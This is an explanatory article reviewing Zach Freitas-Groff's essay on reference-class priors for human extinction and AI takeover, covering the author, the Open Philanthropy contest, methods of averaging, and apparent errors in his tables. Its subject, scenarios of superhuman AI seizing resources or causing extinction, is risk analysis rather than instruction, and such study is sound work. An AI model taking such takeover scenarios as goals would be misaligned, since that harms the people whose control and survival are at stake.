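# Zach Freitas-Groff's reference-class priors on AGI catastrophe and takeover

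## The author, the contest question and the case for starting from past cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the danger from superhuman artificial intelligence by tallying the outcomes of past events that resemble its arrival. His averages put the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 at about 0.03% to 4%, and the share of current human resources it would come to control at about 16% to 26%.

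Freitas-Groff uses "superhuman AGI" to mean artificial general intelligence that exceeds human ability. No such system existed when he wrote, so he had no outcomes to count. Instead he used reference classes, which are sets of past cases to which the new event plausibly belongs, such as the emergence of humans among other species or the known threats to human survival. The frequency of disaster in such a set gives a prior, the probability one starts from before weighing arguments specific to AI. He called the exercise rough and non-academic, and encouraged readers to adjust the numbers.

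### The author

Freitas-Groff wrote the essay as a doctoral student in economics at Stanford University, after working as a research analyst at Innovations for Poverty Action and at Northwestern University's Global Poverty Research Lab. In his main economics paper, he studied how long policy choices last. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) describes a data set of more than 800 state policies that American voters decided in close referendums since 1900. According to Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute that funded the work, he compared measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed and found that passage makes a policy 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

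Freitas-Groff has also co-written papers on welfare policy and animal suffering. *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues, 2025) found that people who restrict what aid recipients may choose act mostly from motives other than the recipients' welfare. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) re-examined a 1995 model that had implied that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature. In a talk on the paper, Groff explained that an error in the model undid that conclusion, and that enjoyment may predominate for some species.

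He now makes grants at Longview Philanthropy, which recommends AI grants to large donors. In September 2026, Longview listed him as an AI Program Officer with a focus on digital minds and on AI governance in the European Union. "Digital minds" refers to the possibility that AI systems are conscious or have interests that matter morally. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, posted under his forum name, zdgroff (2026), he invited proposals on what it would mean for a model to experience something as good or bad, how accurately models can report on their own states, and how society should respond.

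His public remarks on AI risk are more divided than his job might suggest. In forum comments, zdgroff said his best guess was that AI risk is the most pressing problem. Yet he was disappointed when 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, shifted its focus to AGI. One of his reasons was that the case for putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism (roughly, giving great moral weight to the far future), and possibly a willingness to pursue very small chances of affecting very large stakes. Another was that AGI had come to look nearer, but the case for an existential threat had not obviously grown stronger. He also thinks that weak prospects for regulation in the United States make European rules more important, since they might be the only ones.

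In the comments under *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freitas-Groff wrote that his own probabilities are all higher than the essay's priors. The exercise had nonetheless lowered his estimate of extinction as such and raised his estimate of how much AI will matter. Asked about human autonomy, he estimated that AI will erode it over about 10% of our future, a figure he called rough and nebulous.

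### The contest question

He wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation with a large AI programme, and the essay won a second prize. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked each entrant to address one of two questions:

- How likely is it that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043?
- If AGI arrives by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system?

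The organisers loosely defined AGI as AI that can be trained quickly and cheaply to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or below. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, whose answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the 2043 question and from about 5% to 50% on the catastrophe question. The second range is the natural comparison for the essay's figures, though it comes from one organisation's staff. David Thorstad, commenting on the announcement, called the organisation's views on AI "strong and niche" and asked for a broader panel. Jason Schukraft replied that the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which outside judges could not easily represent.

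Freitas-Groff's essay is relevant to the catastrophe question but does not quite answer it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. When a commenter asked about the unclear boundaries of that definition, Schukraft answered that entrants could stick to recognisable cases such as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Freitas-Groff wanted quantities precise enough to compare with other events, so he measured extinction and, separately, the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI ends up controlling, which he called takeover. Extinction is too narrow for the contest's purposes because it leaves out cases where humanity survives but permanently loses its influence over what happens. Takeover, however, includes cases that are not catastrophes, since AI could run much of the world and leave everyone better off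 if people still decide what AI systems do with the resources.

He therefore expects existential risk to fall between his two ranges. This is plausible, but the extinction figure is a probability, while the takeover figure is mostly an expected share. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything or a certainty that it controls a fifth. If a catastrophe requires AI to end up controlling nearly everything, its probability cannot be much higher than the expected share, so the takeover range still works as an upper bound. That bound would not apply to a permanent dystopia in which AI controls only a modest part of the world.

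### Why start from past cases

Psychologists call this kind of forecasting the outside view, in which the forecaster asks how similar cases went and sets aside, at least at first, the details of the case in hand. Freitas-Groff bases his argument on two sources. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, writing about decisions in organisations in 1993, held that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than forecasting from the details of the case, when people apply both methods with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in comparable cases, and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff reasons that forecasters facing a new problem should use the method that has worked on problems whose answers are now known. He adds that reference-class forecasts usually feel wrong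 to the people making them, so the strangeness of comparing AI with the species that did the most harm to woolly mammoths should not count for much by itself.

Freitas-Groff's more interesting argument is that past cases can test the claims behind the fear of AI. One such claim is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. If this is true of intelligence in general, it should hold for intelligent animals too, and we can check what happened when they appeared. Freitas-Groff concedes that some arguments about AI concern machine learning in particular, but he thinks even these would plausibly carry over to other minds that a selection process shaped indirectly, as evolution shaped ours. But humans drove other species to extinction, while the other great apes, as far as he knows, did not. The result of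 the test therefore depends on whether superhuman AGI would be to us as humans were to mammoths or as chimpanzees are to mice, and we can't tell which from the animal record.

He also says that people tend to anchor on a number and adjust from it, so it helps if that number has a sensible basis. He adds that most people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero or one, and the chance of extinction may well be in that range.

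### Two objections

The best-known attack on this style of argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end debates. Once they had picked a reference class, they treated any further argument about the details of AI as a symptom of bias. Freitas-Groff answers that a reference class should start the conversation by providing a base rate, which one then updates on the specific arguments, ideally by asking how much each should multiply the odds.

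This answers the complaint about halting, but it is less effective against another argument in the same post, about why the outside view works at all. Yudkowsky cited an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished earlier essays. Here the forecaster has many past cases that resemble one another as closely as they resemble the new one. There is no such set of cases for the arrival of superhuman AGI. Kokotajlo made the same point more bluntly in *Taboo "Outside View"*. Someone had told him that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, and he replied that this was exactly backwards, because the method would work far better if we had seen several. The evidence from Kahneman and Tetlock thus supports the use of base rates in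 general, but it supports these particular base rates only weakly, and a number drawn from the wrong reference class can mislead even as a starting point.

The other objection is that people can each pick a reference class that gives the answer they already held. Yudkowsky called this "reference-class tennis". One commenter had classed the hope of a technological singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have allegedly come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson grouped the singularity with the growth spurts that farming and industry set off. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life.

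Freitas-Groff finds this informative but not damning. He says that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of frequencies across many classes hints at a reasonable range, and that readers can see which classes a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. The last reply seems to me the strongest, or at least the hardest to dispute. His tables show that worry about AI rises with the weight given to what humans did to animals, which is useful to know whatever one's own view. The other two replies only partly answer the objection. To judge that one class is more plausible than another, a forecaster has to reason about what AI is like, which means taking the inside view again. And the spread depends on which classes Freitas-Groff chose. He doesn't include failed prophecies of a new world or the origin of life, and either could change the averages.

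### How the averages work

Freitas-Groff reduces dozens of estimates to a few numbers by averaging them in two ways. The weighted arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, with some estimates counting for more than others. The geometric mean of odds comes from converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back into a probability. Suppose three equally weighted reference classes gave the following made-up estimates.

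| Estimate | Odds | Natural log of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 30% | 0.4286 | −0.85 |

The arithmetic mean is 10.3%, nearly all of which comes from the 30% estimate. The log odds average −4.88, so the geometric mean of the odds is 0.0076, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75%. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to how small the lowest estimate is. If that estimate fell from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the geometric mean would drop to 0.16%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 10.3%.

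The same effect produces the essay's extinction range of 0.03% to 4%. The low end is the geometric mean of the fifty-year estimates and the high end is the arithmetic mean, so the hundredfold gap reflects a choice of formula. The better formula depends on what the estimates represent. If exactly one reference class is the right model of AI and nobody knows which, using the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each class is to be the right one, follows from the laws of probability. If the estimates are more like several forecasters' noisy guesses at a single number, there is a good case for the geometric mean, and Freitas-Groff cites a 2021 argument by Jaime Sevilla for pooling forecasts that way. Reference classes fit either description, which may be why he reports both means.

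An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were. Freitas-Groff therefore winsorises, replacing a 0 or a 1 with the next most extreme value in the set. Oddly, an estimate of zero can then produce a higher mean than a small positive estimate. If the three estimates above were 0, 1% and 30%, the zero would count as 1% and the geometric mean would be 3.4%, compared with 0.75% when the lowest estimate was 0.01%.

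Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgment. Within a class, he starts with equal weights, reduces them for near-duplicate estimates, and occasionally adjusts them when intuition strongly favours one estimate. Across classes, he gives the most weight to the emergence of relatively intelligent species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to everything else. He raised the weight on species after looking into the fate of other kinds of human, which he judged too unclear to form a separate class. The weights affect both averages. In the invented example, giving the 30% estimate half of the total weight raises the arithmetic mean to 15.3% and the geometric mean to 2.0%. Freitas-Groff published his spreadsheet and invited readers to try their own weights.

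Freitas-Groff computes most figures over three horizons: the first ten years of superhuman AGI, the first fifty, and its whole existence. Some risks, like asteroids, are naturally expressed as a chance per year, and others as a chance per event. He says the question that ultimately matters is whether a preventable catastrophe ever happens. Risk should grow with the horizon, but it doesn't always in his tables, because it is hard to say what counts as one "event". For deaths caused by current AI systems, the fifty-year figure is hundreds of times larger than the figure for the invention as a whole, which he attributes to a fluke of curve-fitting.

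The headline extinction range uses the fifty-year horizon, but its wording is slightly inconsistent. Fifty years from the arrival of superhuman AGI ends in 2070 only if it arrived in about 2020. For someone who expects it in 2040, the 0.03% to 4% range covers the period to 2090.

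## How the essay estimates the chance of human extinction

Freitas-Groff drew his extinction estimates from five reference classes. From most weight to least, they are the arrival of intelligent species, known threats to human survival, product defects, accidents with existing AI systems, and threatening inventions. The essay gives no numerical weights for whole classes, but weights of 15, 10, 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all six of its pooled extinction averages. With these weights, inventions do not affect the averages, although they appear in the tables, and over half of the weight goes to the first class, which covers what newly arrived intelligent species did to other species.

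### Humans among other species

Arguments about AI often compare humans facing superhuman AGI to animals facing humans. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, compares our future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the risk this comparison implies. According to a 2008 paper by Anthony Barnosky, about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. If superhuman AGI would affect us as humans affected megafauna, the prior for our extinction is 50%.

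But humans may be a special case among the great apes, since Freitas-Groff knows of no extinction that the others caused. He divides the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, to get 6.25%. This averages one loss of 50% with seven losses of zero, as if superhuman AGI had a one-in-eight chance of resembling humans and otherwise resembled another great ape. Dividing by the 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%.

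Those odds seem hard to justify. Superhuman AGI exceeds human ability by definition, so the most capable ape looks like a better guide than a randomly chosen one. Freitas-Groff acknowledges near the end of the essay that humans, the exceptional species, are also the most intelligent, which could mean that AGI threatens us more than we threatened other animals. The divisor also depends on how biologists classify apes. When he counts genera instead of species, he starts from a 67% loss and divides by the four great ape genera, which gives 16.8%, nearly three times the species figure.

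He also includes some milder cases. On current trends, about 16% of mammal species will be extinct within a century. He counts invasive mammals because they suddenly bring new abilities to an ecosystem, even if they are no smarter than the native animals. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

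Humans also seem to have done more damage where they arrived suddenly. They wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they were newcomers, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this to the worry about fast takeoff, in which AI becomes far more capable in a short time. Someone who expects a fast takeoff has reason to start their estimate from the higher percentages.

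One objection is that humans killed other species through hunting and disease, which may have little to do with AI. Freitas-Groff replies that both are ways of expanding into an ecosystem without regard for the species already there, and AI could do that by its own means. He leans slightly towards thinking the species figures are too low, because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence, but he notes that humans, unlike mammoths, may get to design their more intelligent competitor.

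### Other human species

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Linch suggested that our position when AI arrives may be more like that of another human species when *Homo sapiens* arrived than like a mammoth's. Such species had ecological niches similar to ours, and Linch conjectured that AI would compete with us for resources more than we compete with elephants.

Freitas-Groff broadly agreed, but thought the record was too unclear to derive a number from it. He thought *Homo sapiens* had probably not caused most of the extinctions, with Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis* as possible exceptions. He did not count species that disappeared by interbreeding with ours, and he cited a paper that attributed most of the rest to climate change. That left perhaps one species out of about 18, or 5.6%, close to the top of the range he already had from other animals. Linch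 pointed out that scholars had once blamed the climate for the megafauna extinctions too, but that explanation has since lost support. Freitas-Groff replied that he didn't know whether the same would happen here.

Dividing by 18 probably understates the rate. *Homo habilis*, for example, died out long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so its extinction isn't evidence of what happens to a species that meets a more capable one. If only six of the 18 had met *Homo sapiens*, one loss would give a rate of 17%.

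### Counting computations instead of years

Humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, and AI might work much faster. Freitas-Groff therefore converts the species estimates to ten-year and fifty-year figures using two measures of time and combines the results.

On the biological clock, Freitas-Groff assumes that AI does as much damage in its first ten or fifty years as a new species does in the same time. In the estimates based on humans, that damage is about zero. He doubts the true figure is exactly zero, but gives this approach some weight because even a superhuman system may need time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

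The other clock counts computations. It relies on *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation that brains and evolution perform. The conversion has three steps:

1. Freitas-Groff combined Cotra's estimates of computation per human with historical population figures, to estimate how many computations humanity had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions.
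2. He took from Cotra's forecast a distribution over when superhuman AI arrives and how much computation it has used by then.
3. He calculated the chance that AI would add at least humanity's total within ten years, and within fifty.

The chance was 24.7% over ten years and 100% over fifty for the megafauna, and 21% to 22% over ten years for the extinctions of the modern era. When time is measured by the amount of thinking a newcomer does, the 50% loss of megafauna becomes 12.4% over ten years and stays at 50% over fifty. The method assumes that extinctions keep pace with this thinking, although hunting animals and clearing land also take physical time.

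It is less clear how he combined the clocks. He says he weighted them equally, but the fifty-year species mean is 75% of the lifetime mean, which implies that he gave computations three-quarters of the weight. Equal weights would lower the pooled fifty-year mean from 3.75% to roughly 2.6%.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, a date that "no longer seems plausible" according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The model assumed that effective compute, which is computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The biggest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. When John Crox put the corrected rates into a later version of the model, the expected date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

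Recent forecasts are even shorter. In March 2026, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts she had made in January for software tasks were already much too conservative. By November, she was arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Tadepalli disagrees in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), because evidence that AI speeds up AI research doesn't show that the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in every other field.

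None of this changes the headline extinction range, because the fifty-year multiplier on the computation clock was already 100%. But the ten-year figures should rise, since faster growth would push the ten-year species mean from 1.64% towards the fifty-year mean of 6.69%. The size of the increase depends on whether one counts better algorithms as well as more computation, because most of Cotra's error concerned algorithms.

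### Known threats to human survival

The class with the second-largest weight consists of dangers whose risk of causing extinction someone has estimated empirically. Freitas-Groff took most of the estimates from three sources: Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a 2017 paper on biological weapons by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, and a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation. The highest estimate is for bioterrorism, at about 1 in 90,000 a year. Pamlin and Armstrong put nuclear war at 1 in 2 million, though their measure also includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. Ord's figure for a large asteroid in an average century works out at about 1 in 1.5 million a year.

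The mean is about one in a million a year, or 0.005% over fifty years. The average of Ord's estimates of total natural risk is almost the same. He based those estimates largely on how long humans and similar species have survived.

Freitas-Groff gives two reasons to start from numbers like these. First, superhuman AI is among the things that people say could cause extinction, and little besides argument supports the claim. He would bet that educated readers who read chapters on asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI without any social context would find the dangers similar. Second, extinction is difficult whatever the cause, because almost everyone has to die at around the same time.

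He nonetheless expects the class to understate the danger from AI, partly because a system pursuing a goal might seek out survivors, unlike an asteroid. There is also a selection effect, since people can only study natural risks if they have survived them so far. But researchers have vetted these threats better than they have vetted AI, so AI may deserve a lower figure. He thinks the risk per event is a better guide than the risk per year if AI is most dangerous when it first appears. The mean risk per event is 0.12%, more than twenty times the fifty-year figure.

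One entry, the collapse of the vacuum of space, has an outsized effect on the geometric mean. Ord cites an upper bound of 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ a year for it. Freitas-Groff's summary table lists the class's minimum as exactly 0, and his method replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate. If he had used Ord's figure with equal weights, the class's geometric mean would have been below 10⁻⁴⁰, and the pooled geometric mean would have fallen by many orders of magnitude. The low end of the headline range therefore depends on replacing the estimate for an almost impossible event with one for a moderately unlikely event.

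### Product defects and AI accidents

The product class has a mean of 2.29%, but it mixes very different outcomes. The rates range from 58.5% for car models being recalled within fifty years of production, through 1.35% for manufacturers withdrawing new drugs for safety reasons, to about 2 in 10 billion for dying from recalled meat. Freitas-Groff finds the class uninformative, mainly because nobody knows which defect in a car corresponds to a catastrophic one in an AI system. Recalls also become more common as a society grows more careful, so a high recall rate can be a sign of safety.

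For AI accidents, he used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. He fitted statistical distributions to the number of deaths per year and extrapolated to 8 billion deaths. He counted at most a few dozen incidents involving deaths, and fewer than ten on a more reasonable count. None of the twelve fits passed a statistical test. Nine gave a probability of zero. The other three used a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare events far larger than any on record, and they account for the whole fifty-year mean of 0.072%. He calls the class uninformative about extinction, which seems right.

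The printed summary also lists a geometric mean for this class, 0.139%, that is higher than the maximum, 0.104%, which is impossible. The maximum appears to be the ten-year figure copied into the fifty-year row, where the correct value would be about 0.52%. Even with that correction, the geometric mean exceeds the arithmetic mean, because Freitas-Groff replaced the nine zeros only when calculating the geometric mean.

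### Threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff also asked what people should conclude from having survived earlier inventions. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story of near-extinction. None had caused extinction, but ten such cases don't prove that the risk is zero.

Let p be the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. Before looking at the record, he gives p a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard choice for someone with no other information. Its density is proportional to p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^(−0.5), which is highest near 0 and 1 and has a mean of 50%. The probability of seeing no extinctions in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the two gives p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^(n − 0.5), which is the shape of a Beta(0.5, n + 0.5) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b), so the updated chance of extinction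 is

0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2).

With ten categories of invention, this gives 1/22, or 4.5%, which is his ten-year estimate. His fifty-year estimate is 5.0%, which corresponds to nine categories, presumably because one is too recent to have a fifty-year record.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. Before the first invention, when n = 0, the formula gives a 50% chance of extinction. A uniform prior, another common choice, would give 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% for the same ten categories. The way of counting matters even more. When Freitas-Groff counts individual inventions instead of categories, n rises to about 91 and the ten-year estimate falls to 0.5%. He regards the class as giving an upper bound, since it leaves out everything else we know about survival, including the hundreds of thousands of years humans have existed.

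His tables also include what he labels a "99th percentile", calculated as 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 36.9% for ten categories. This is the risk per invention at which a clean record would have had only a 1% chance of occurring, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.01 for p. It is a reasonable upper limit, and he describes it correctly in his summary, but it is not the 99th percentile of the updated distribution. That percentile is the value that p has a 99% chance of being below, which is about 27.6% for ten categories.

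### The pooled figures

These are the fifty-year means for each class, with the weights that reproduce his totals.

| Reference class | Implied weight | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent species | 15 | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known threats | 10 | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Product defects | 2 | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI accidents | 1 | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Threatening inventions | 0 | 3.94% | 2.78% |
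| **Pooled** | | **3.75%** | **0.032%** |

The species reference class accounts for about 95% of the pooled arithmetic mean. Known threats add almost nothing, and including them mostly lowers the mean by reducing the weight on species. Giving inventions the same weight as product defects would barely change the arithmetic mean and would raise the geometric mean to only about 0.04%.

The estimate depends most on whether the species figure is divided by the number of ape or primate species. If the megafauna figure of 50% were the only species estimate, the pooled arithmetic mean would be about 27% with no division, 3.5% after dividing that figure by eight great ape species, and 0.2% after dividing it by 450 primate species. A reader who accepts everything else in the essay could therefore defend any of these means, depending on which animals seem most like superhuman AGI.

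### Checking the headline

The stated means of about 0.03% and 4% match the pooled figures, but the species mean used to calculate them is 6.69% in the summary and 8.24% in the detailed section on species. The ten-year and lifetime means are also higher in the detailed section, so this is probably not a typing error. Freitas-Groff may have changed the weights within the class and updated only one set of results. His online copy also contains both values. Using 8.24% would change the pooled range to about 0.04% to 4.6%, a small difference given that the top of the range is roughly a hundred times the bottom.

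Freitas-Groff also writes that different ways of combining the classes give priors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, but he doesn't show how he got that range. The lower figure is close to the pooled ten-year geometric mean of 0.007%, and the upper figure is close to the 16.8% for great ape genera. Neither is a fifty-year pooled result. The individual estimates range from zero to 67%.

The phrase "by 2070" in the summary doesn't fit the estimate. It probably comes from the contest question, where 2070 is the deadline for AGI to appear. Another entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimates about a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control if someone develops AGI by 2070. Freitas-Groff's range also assumes that superhuman AGI arrives. To get a probability of extinction by 2070, one would have to multiply that range by the chance that superhuman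 AGI arrives by then, and allow for the years remaining.

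## How the essay estimates the share of resources AI would control

The takeover range of 16% to 26% is AI's expected share of resources, not the chance that a misaligned system seizes power. Freitas-Groff comes closest to estimating that chance near the end of the essay, where he says that a world where force or manipulation keeps humans confined to Earth could be ten times as likely as extinction. He doesn't derive that figure from any reference class.

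Freitas-Groff also describes takeover as the fraction of the future value of human civilisation that AI will determine, which can differ a lot from the fraction of resources it controls. Most of what a modern economy produces depends on electricity, but the power grid doesn't control the economy. AI could likewise matter enormously to how the future goes while people own and direct all of it. He moves between the two definitions without comment, and his four inputs don't fit either exactly.

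### Resources taken from other species

The first input comes from the same animals as the extinction estimate. Here he wants to know how much of what other species had a newly intelligent species takes for itself. For humans, the answer varies widely with the measure:

- Humans use about 50% of the world's land, but only 15% of its surface, because most of that is ocean.
- Humans and the species they have domesticated make up 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all biomass.
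- Wildlife populations have declined by 69% on average since 1970, or 91% if one extends the trend back a few centuries.

Freitas-Groff also enters 100% twice, for land and for the Earth's surface, assuming that human land use keeps growing at its past rate. The wildlife figures seem closest to what he wants because they measure what other species lost, whereas people can use land that wild animals still live on. However, those figures give the average decline across populations, not the share of all wild animals that disappeared.

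As with extinction, Freitas-Groff includes versions of these figures divided by the number of ape or primate species, so 50% of land becomes 6.25% or 0.11%. The mean over a species' whole existence is 12.0%. For the first fifty years he uses 5.99%, the average of zero under the biological clock and the full value under the computation clock.

### Governments and corporations

For its second input, the essay treats organisations as intelligences made of many people. If governments and companies can think better than any individual, they may be the only superhuman agents anyone has observed, and their share of the world's resources is a precedent for AI's share.

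| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People who are citizens of some state | 99.9% |
| Corporate assets as a share of global assets | 53.6% |
| US government spending as a share of GDP | 43.7% |
| US central government spending as a share of GDP | 33.0% |
| Government employees as a share of workers in OECD countries | 17.9% |
| Government assets as a share of global assets | 9.4% |

Another entry, 63.0%, is labeled corporate assets but is the sum of the corporate and government figures. The mean is 40.1%. Freitas-Groff halves this to 20.0% for both the first ten and the first fifty years, again to allow for the biological clock.

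Citizenship is the weakest of these measures. Nearly everyone belongs to a state, but that doesn't mean states control nearly everything people have. Citizenship also strongly raises the geometric mean, because odds grow very large as a share approaches 100%. This helps explain why the geometric mean for organisations, 58.8% before halving, is higher than the arithmetic mean.

Freitas-Groff acknowledges that an organisation's resources are hard to separate from those of the people in it. People also hand resources to governments and companies willingly, which they might not do with AI. He considered drawing an extinction estimate from this class too, using the projected loss of 90% of minority languages or the fall in American self-employment from nearly 100% before the Industrial Revolution to about 10%. He decided these were mostly cases of absorption.

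### Inventions that transformed the world

For the third input, Freitas-Groff asks how often major inventions have changed the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. He uses the same prior as for threatening inventions, but here some of the transformations have happened. If k of n inventions were transformative, the estimate is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

Over fifty years this gives 17.8% for inventions that seemed potentially transformative and 1.3% for historic inventions in general. The weighted mean is 13.7%, which implies that he gave the first figure three-quarters of the weight. He considers the result about right for AI, perhaps a little low. This record is more informative than the one for extinction, which consists entirely of zeros. But he decided both which inventions had seemed transformative beforehand and which turned out to be, and it is hard to keep knowledge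 of the outcome from influencing the first judgment.

The ten-year mean is 15.0%, which is higher than the fifty-year mean, even though any invention that transforms the world within ten years has also done so within fifty. As with threatening inventions, this is probably because recent inventions don't yet have a fifty-year record.

### Automation

The last input is an extrapolation of how much work machines will do. Freitas-Groff started from a 2017 McKinsey report on the share of work activities that technology could automate, and made a second version using a 2023 Goldman Sachs report. For the first ten years of superhuman AI, the two versions give 36.1% and 16.3% of the work people did in 2017. For the first fifty years, they give 69.3% and 52.8%. He also used McKinsey's estimates for five countries, which give fifty-year shares of GDP between 52.2% and 63.5%. If the trend continues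 to 2173, AI does almost everything, which he suspects is unrealistic because factors other than AI's abilities should limit automation.

Use of AI at work is still far below these figures. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, Americans spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and it saved them 2.1% of their hours. The hours saved are the better comparison, because someone who uses AI for an hour is still working. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that, in the same survey, the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. A straight line through those two points would not reach 30% until after 2100, though such a simple extrapolation is weak evidence about the future.

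The tasks AI can do are a poor guide to the work it actually does. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that some workers use generative AI in nearly every occupation, but that fewer than 3% of job tasks are ones for which most of the workers who perform them use it. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes limit some uses, and people take time to learn the tools. The survey covers only generative AI, and its findings don't refute Freitas-Groff's forecasts, which concern the decades after superhuman AI arrives.

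The printed fifty-year mean for automation, 30.5%, also cannot be an average of the seven estimates, because the lowest is 52.2%. Their simple average is 58.3%, almost twice the printed figure. He may have halved this input too, but he doesn't say so in the essay.

### What the average assumes

These four inputs measure different things. The animal and organisation figures are shares of something that already exists, the invention figure is a probability, and the automation figure is the proportion of work that machines perform. Freitas-Groff notes that a chance of transformation is "quite a different way of thinking" about control, but he averages it with the rest.

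Treating a 13.7% chance of transformation as an expected share of 13.7% assumes that a transformative technology controls all resources and any other technology controls none. The Industrial Revolution changed nearly every part of life, but people still owned the factories. If transformation would put only half of all resources under AI's control, this input should be about 7%. The automation figure needs a similar assumption, that whatever does the work also controls the proceeds. This is false for a dishwasher but could be true for an AI system that runs a company and decides how to spend its profits. We can't tell from the amount of work automated how many systems will be in that position.

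The pooled means also depend on the weights, which Freitas-Groff doesn't state. Weights of 2 each for animals, organisations and inventions and 1 for automation reproduce all three of his pooled arithmetic means. These weights give animals two-sevenths of the total, compared with over half in the extinction estimate, although he writes that he gives animals the most weight overall. With these weights, correcting the automation mean to 58.3% would raise the pooled fifty-year mean from 15.7% to about 20%.

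### Why the upper figure is probably a mistake

These are the pooled results over each period.

| Period | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 14.1% | 0.83% |
| First fifty years | 15.7% | 25.8% |
| Ever | 33.0% | 3.3% |

The headline range of 16% to 26% comes from the two fifty-year figures. But the geometric mean rises from under 1% to 26% and then falls to 3%, which would imply that AI is expected to gain about a quarter of the world's resources and later lose most of them. The geometric means for the separate inputs don't rise and then fall in this way.

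| Input | First fifty years | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.014% | 0.028% |
| Organisations | 29.4% | 58.8% |
| Inventions | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Automation | 55.8% | 99.9% |

Each fifty-year input is equal to or lower than the corresponding "ever" input. Lowering an input can never raise a weighted geometric mean of odds, so the weights that gave 3.3% for "ever" must give 3.3% or less for fifty years, not 25.8%.

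Weighting animals, organisations and inventions equally and leaving out automation reproduces the ten-year and "ever" geometric means, so the same method should give roughly the correct fifty-year figure. The fifty-year log odds for those three inputs are −8.87, −0.88 and −2.29. They average −4.01, or a probability of 1.8%. Including automation, with the weights that reproduce the arithmetic means, would give 3.2%.

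The fifty-year formula most likely left out the animals, whose tiny geometric mean would have lowered the result. Without them, the remaining three inputs give 27% with equal weights, or 23% with the weights from the arithmetic means. But 25.8% is also the ten-year arithmetic mean for automation, so the formula may instead have referred to the wrong cell. Both explanations are inferences from the printed tables. Freitas-Groff's online copy has the same 25.8%.

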